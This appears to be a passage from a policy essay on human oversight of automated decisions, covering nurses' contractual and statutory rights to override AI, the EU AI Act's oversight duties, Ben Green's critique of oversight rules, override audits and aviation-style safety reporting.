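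After the July ruling, the employees' lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta staff who knew how the company had used AI to select people for layoffs to contact them. Orrick had said he might reconsider if new evidence emerged about "whether and how AI was used". A witness might not have been enough to stop the layoffs, because the employees also had to show irreparable harm, but would have given Orrick a reason to doubt Meta's account.

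Testimony from a manager who knows only what happened in her own team, or from a former employee who may have a grudge, is still useful if it helps lawyers identify which documents to request. A judge is more likely to order a company to produce "the ranking circulated on 4 May" than everything it has on AI. Richard Roll helped the British sub-postmasters in a similar way when he revealed that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

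There are also limits on what an insider can disclose. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids an employer from punishing someone who testifies in a case under it, but that doesn't give her a general right to copy confidential files. If the company's lawyers had directed bias tests, as at Workday, and she had seen the results, the privilege over those results would belong to the company and she could not waive it. She could still describe what she saw people do with the scores.

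### Who pays and who is named

Rivers didn't need to find out who had written or approved the chatbot's answer before he ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt. This helps claimants, who can be paid sooner and by someone with money. But a claimant may also win without anyone learning which manager ignored a warning, and that manager's career may be unaffected.

Paying people who sue may not change an organisation's behaviour. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and saves $5,000 on each, a total of $5 million. If 20 people sue and each wins $20,000, the insurer pays $400,000 and is still $4.6 million ahead, before legal costs. If all 1,000 could recover their $5,000 in a class action, the saving would disappear. This is why Workday is fighting so hard over who may join the case against it, and why agreements to arbitrate individually are so valuable to employers.

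The State of Michigan paid the $20 million settlement, and the court judgments in *Cahoo* did not require any official to pay. To discipline the people who let MiDAS decide fraud cases alone, the agency would have had to start a separate process under its own employment rules.

If individuals were easier to sue, the people sued would not necessarily be the right ones. Mr Dolan's lawyer can find Ms Hughes's name in his file, but the executive's name is on a purchase contract that Mr Dolan has never seen, and the designer of the number box works for another company. A lawyer who had to choose a defendant early might well sue the clerk, who could least afford to pay.

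The families suing over nH Predict left room for individuals in their complaint by suing 50 unnamed defendants, listed as "Does 1–50", along with the three companies. UnitedHealth Group answered that federal rules do not allow this and that the 50 "do not exist".

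## Rules that let staff refuse safely

Courts usually deal with a wrong automated decision years after it does harm. A rule that let Ms Hughes set aside the score of 41 without risking her job could help Mr Dolan before the agency posted his letter. Unions, legislators and regulators have written or proposed such rules. Most leave employers a way to avoid them, and few have been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effects.

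### A right to override without discipline

National Nurses United has made the most direct proposal. The principles it printed in its magazine, National Nurse (2024), would let clinicians override AI and other health software when this is clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". That would protect clinicians who override correctly, but it might not protect those who make a mistake, because a hospital could argue that an override that harmed the patient was not clinically appropriate. Clinicians would be safer if the wording covered any override they reasonably believed to be appropriate, as whistleblower laws cover honest mistakes.

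The right also helps only when the software produces an output to reject. The magazine cites research that found a sepsis warning system used at hundreds of hospitals missed more than 67% of cases. To catch the cases the software misses, nurses also need enough time with their patients.

Euronews (2025) reported that by March 2025 the union had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at American hospitals to demand this protection and a say in how hospitals use AI. Its New York affiliate, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), then won part of what it wanted through a strike.

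### What nurses won in New York

Nearly 15,000 nurses walked out of several New York hospitals on 12 January 2026. The settlements differed by hospital. Gothamist reported that Montefiore, in the Bronx, agreed to let employees use their clinical judgement to override patient care decisions supplied by AI or machine learning. Mount Sinai Hospital agreed that AI would support nurses and that the hospital would notify the union before introducing technology that affects their practice. Nurses at both hospitals had ratified their contracts by 11 February, according to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026).

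The 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian accepted a deal with the hospital's first safeguards on AI and raises of just over 12% across three years, ten days after rejecting an earlier one (Fortune, 2026). A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own judgement. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid this. Schreiber (2026) complains in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* that this protects no jobs. The World Socialist Web Site, which published the article, is hostile to the union's leaders, but the clause quoted in the article does support the complaint.

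If a hospital punishes a nurse for an override, she would normally ask her union to file a grievance, and a neutral arbitrator could cancel the punishment. This can take a long time. In an earlier dispute over staffing, an arbitrator awarded more than $270,000 to intensive care nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, which then asked a federal court to overturn the award. The hospital said that it had tried in good faith to hire people and that the contract did not allow such a penalty, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NewYork-Presbyterian pushes back on 2 legal wins for union*. A later contract at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital protects nurses' clinical judgement from AI and stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a practice that NYSNA says causes long delays.

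Employers may also dispute which software these clauses cover. When Wells and Park listed the AI tools a nurse encounters on a typical day, they left out older scores such as the Braden scale, which adds up points under criteria fixed by experts. A hospital could argue that Montefiore's clause also excludes such scores, and discipline a nurse for departing from one. No arbitration decision on any of the New York AI clauses was found, so it is not yet known how much they protect nurses in practice.

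### The layoffs at Montefiore

Montefiore's contract faced a different test within months. Marilyn Shuler and 11 other nurses worked in utilization review, where they read patients' charts and made the case to insurers that care was necessary. When they returned from the strike, they had to start using Datavant software that speeds up sending records to insurers. Shuler said in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that they assumed it was there to clear a backlog, but managers told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone.

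On 28 May, the hospital wrote to all 12 nurses to say that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) gives the date as 12 July. Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, later wrote that the layoffs took effect on 1 September and that two doctors and AI software had replaced the nurses (Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients*).

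Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Another of the nurses, Ajita Mathew, said that managers had told the nurses Datavant was not AI but had not explained how the department would work without them. According to Truthdig, Datavant's website calls it an AI platform.

Shaiju Kalathil, a union official at the hospital, said in NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that the layoffs violated the new contract. The release doesn't quote the clause he meant. The override clause that Gothamist described doesn't seem to cover layoffs, because it protects nurses who disagree with the software, not nurses whose jobs are cut. If Montefiore had also accepted wording like NewYork-Presbyterian's, it would have had to discuss the layoffs but could still have made them. No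 ruling on the alleged breach was found.

Shuler asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". If two doctors now do that review, Montefiore can reply that they are even more qualified than a nurse. But two people handling the files of 12 would have only five minutes per case instead of 30, unless the software saves them most of the work.

### Bills to protect clinicians who override

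California's AB 2575, which the California Nurses Association (2026) supports, would give clinicians a statutory right to override technology, whether or not they have a union. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill as it stood in April 2026 would bar employers from retaliating against a worker for overriding technology when she judged this appropriate for her patient. It would also protect a worker from retaliation for relying in good faith on technology her employer had approved. This second protection is fair to a nurse who trusted a tool her hospital gave her, but it weakens the bill's effect on her decisions, because following a wrong output would still be safer for her than a mistaken override.

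A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences worried that the bill might "go too far" by shifting all professional accountability from employees to the employer. Legislators then narrowed the bill. The board noted in May that the amended text forbids retaliation based "solely" on a worker overriding or relying on the automated system, and leaves intact the worker's duty to meet the usual standard of care. Keeping that duty addresses the committee's worry, but the word "solely" creates a large loophole, since an employer with any other genuine reason could say that the override was not the sole one. Amber Lynch's late paperwork at naviHealth would probably have been enough. By contrast, federal whistleblowers have to show only that their disclosure contributed to the punishment.

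Under the bill, a worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner (California Legislature), which should cost her much less than a lawsuit. In lawsuits by patients, a hospital or vendor could no longer escape liability by arguing that a nurse's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between its own conduct and the harm, according to CalMatters (2026). Both houses took up the bill on 31 August, the last day of the session. No report was found that the governor had signed or vetoed it.

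The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would go further. It would require hospitals and health plans to allow timely overrides, train staff and set up a committee that includes non-managers and labour representatives (PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*). The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights would enforce part of it. The bill had not advanced by May 2026, according to Congress.wiki, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

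### What hospitals say against it

Hospitals argue that AI makes nurses more efficient and eases burnout and understaffing. Kaiser Permanente told reporters that its technology helps nurses "work more effectively" (ArcaMax). That is a reason to use the software, but not to punish a nurse who finds a mistake in it. According to the California State Assembly, some health professionals who opposed AB 2575 told legislators that AI works best as a tool to support licensed staff. The bill's supporters say something similar.

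Employers have a better argument when they cite evidence that many overrides are wrong, as those of most bail judges were. If a hospital could never act against staff for bad overrides, careless staff would put patients at risk. AB 2575 partly meets this objection by keeping the standard of care, so a hospital could still discipline a nurse who ignored obvious signs of sepsis. The hospital would have to show what was wrong with her care rather than point to the alert.

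Managers also want to introduce technology quickly. This came up in 2025, when Kaiser Permanente negotiated an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) reports that the unions wanted to take part as soon as someone identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers questioned whether this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation chose technology. Both sides accepted that leaving workers out often causes delays.

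They agreed on a national task force of five union and five management members, and on training for the more than 3,500 local teams in which staff and managers already meet. The task force can share information, discuss concerns and make recommendations, so a manager could hear a nurse's objection there and go ahead anyway. But the nurse would have raised it before the hospital spent the money, when changing course is cheaper. Kochan and colleagues watched the negotiations with both sides' consent, and Kochan had earlier presented both sides with a framework for involving workers, so they aren't entirely detached observers. They call the agreement a promising foundation and don't yet report its effects on the wards.

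### Duties to keep a competent person in charge

Another kind of rule specifies who must make the decision. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Mr Dolan's score came from a learned model, Ms Hughes could argue that someone who may override only eight files a month lacks the necessary authority.

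She would have to wait to make that argument, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. National authorities will enforce the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each file. It also doesn't expressly forbid employers from disciplining staff for an override, so a caseworker with all the training Article 26 requires could still fear her next performance review.

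Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has set more specific rules for health insurers. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients. State regulators enforce the law. The limit on group data could restrict a tool like nH Predict, which compared each patient with earlier ones, but federal law would probably prevent California from applying that limit to private Medicare plans like those naviHealth served.

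A doctor can sign a refusal without reading the file. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system at the insurer Cigna that compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments. Cigna's doctors then signed off on refusing the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't prevent anyone from getting care, because the review came after treatment. We found no study that measured whether SB 1120 has reduced wrongful refusals.

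Rules against decisions by software "alone" have a similar weakness. California's No Robo Bosses Act covers only discipline and firing that employers leave to AI alone. An Illinois bill would stop hospitals from relying solely on AI for staffing, triage or discharge (Illinois General Assembly). Another California bill, AB 1979, which legislators sent to the governor, would bar AI from independently performing clinical work that the law reserves for licensed staff (Paubox (2026)). Employers such as Meta already say that people make their decisions, so these rules will change little for them unless courts ask what those people actually did, as Britain's data regulator proposes to do.

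Competence can also fade. Joe-Ann Fergus, who runs the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Truthdig that clinicians who start using AI early in their careers are at greater risk of losing skills. A nurse identified as Dennis told ArcaMax about reminders that appear while she is still discussing a medicine with a doctor. A less confident nurse, she said, "might just do it because the computer tells you". Such a nurse might not override the system despite being formally qualified and having full authority to do so.

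### Ben Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make things worse. These rules let an agency use a system that might make serious mistakes, on condition that an employee checks the output. But research shows that people often accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, so the check reassures the public without making the system safe. The agency gets to use software it could not otherwise have justified. When someone is harmed, the officials who bought the software can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

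Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could start.

The evidence on oversight is not bleak enough to support this argument for every system. Call screeners in Allegheny County, for example, spotted many faulty scores. Green could accept this and reply that the county should have had to show in advance that they could. Removing people can also be worse than keeping them, as Michigan's fully automated fraud findings suggest. Green doesn't recommend that agencies remove their staff, but a government that wants to save money could quote him as if he did.

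A review before launch also can't do everything Ms Hughes does. Reviewers could have noticed that a form with one box for walking distance would mislead people whose condition varies, but only someone who opened the physiotherapist's letter could know that Mr Dolan was one of them. And reviewers depend on what officials tell them, as the Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt did.

Green's point about blame is harder to answer, because neither Article 26 nor SB 1120 stops an employer from telling its overseer that she should have caught the error. AB 2575 would deal with part of this by banning the superseding-cause defence, so a hospital could not use a nurse's silence to avoid paying the patient. The hospital could still discipline the nurse for staying silent, unless she could show that it was punishing her solely for relying on the software.

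### Records of overrides and targets for them

An employer can learn whether staff are right to disagree by recording each override, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. It also has to check a sample of the outputs that staff accepted, or it will find only the mistakes of people who disagreed.

Suppose an agency's software makes 5,000 yes-or-no recommendations and staff override 200 of them. An audit finds that 140 of the overrides corrected a mistake and 60 introduced one, so staff reduced the number of wrong decisions by 80. They did so even though their overrides were wrong three times as often as the recommendations they accepted (30% compared with 10%). A manager who audited only the overrides would miss the 480 mistakes among the 4,800 accepted recommendations.

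Hospitals have some evidence that feedback of this kind can improve software. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy et al., 2022) describes a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which staff reviewed computer alerts and had many of them changed or switched off. Weekly alerts fell by about 15%. That gave staff fewer interruptions, but it doesn't show that patients did better.

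Override records can also hurt the staff they identify. The Right to Override Act would limit the sharing of data that identifies clinicians, but Congress.wiki notes that the data could still come out in malpractice cases. An agency could keep names out of routine reports and let only a small review team see them. That would make it somewhat harder to spot an employee whose overrides are consistently bad, which is a real drawback given how much bail judges differed.

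Banning adherence targets would remove the most direct pressure to follow the software's output. A union could negotiate a ban into a contract, or a regulator could make it a condition of using the software. Employers could still get much the same result by setting a target for average length of stay, or by assigning caseloads so heavy that staff have no time to object. A ban would therefore need to cover any measure that gets worse whenever an employee overrides the software. Managers could still judge staff by whether patients had to return to hospital or appeal bodies reversed their decisions, although these measures take longer and depend partly on luck. No study was found that compared staff decisions before and after an employer dropped an adherence target.

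### How aviation treats reported mistakes

For half a century, people in American aviation have been able to report safety problems without being punished for it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

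Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. When the Federal Aviation Administration later finds that someone broke a rule, it normally waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

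People seem to trust the promise, since they have filed about two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the reports.

A hospital or welfare agency would have to alter aviation's reporting waiver. The waiver protects people from the regulator, but the main threat to Ms Hughes is her employer. It also covers only inadvertent violations, so a pilot who forgot to check her altitude could qualify, but a nurse who overrode the system by skipping a sepsis protocol could not. The rule would have to protect deliberate departures made in good faith and reported promptly. Pilots also have a reason to want faults found because they share the danger with their passengers, while the executive who chose Mr Dolan's form does not suffer when a benefit is wrongly refused. We found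 no trial of such a reporting system for automated outputs in hospitals or welfare offices.

### Independent reviewers and executives who must reply

When staff and managers disagree about a system, someone independent could test it. That person needs the right to see documents and must not depend on the organisation for her job. Second Sight, the accountants the Post Office hired, lacked both, whereas the Dutch data protection authority had both. Even legal powers don't guarantee honest answers, since an official misled the ombudsman who examined Robodebt. If the reviewer could suspend the software until she had her answers, managers would have a reason to supply them quickly.

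The remaining proposal is to name one executive who must answer every warning in writing. Wells and Park found that nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. With a named executive, Ms Hughes would know where to send her memo about the 200 metres, and the executive could not claim he had never heard of the problem. He might answer every memo with the same paragraph, so the rule should require him to state what he checked and what he will change, and to send copies to an outside body. It should also leave him free to disagree, since some warnings will be wrong.

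Coroners in England and Wales already use something similar. When an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner writes to whoever could act on it, and they must reply within 56 days, saying what they will do or why they will do nothing. Organisations are not fined for ignoring the letter, and enough have done so that the Chief Coroner began publishing their names in 2025.

Since 2016, British banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for particular areas. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, most firms said that this had improved behaviour, although they had a reason to tell their regulator so. Also in 2016, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job.
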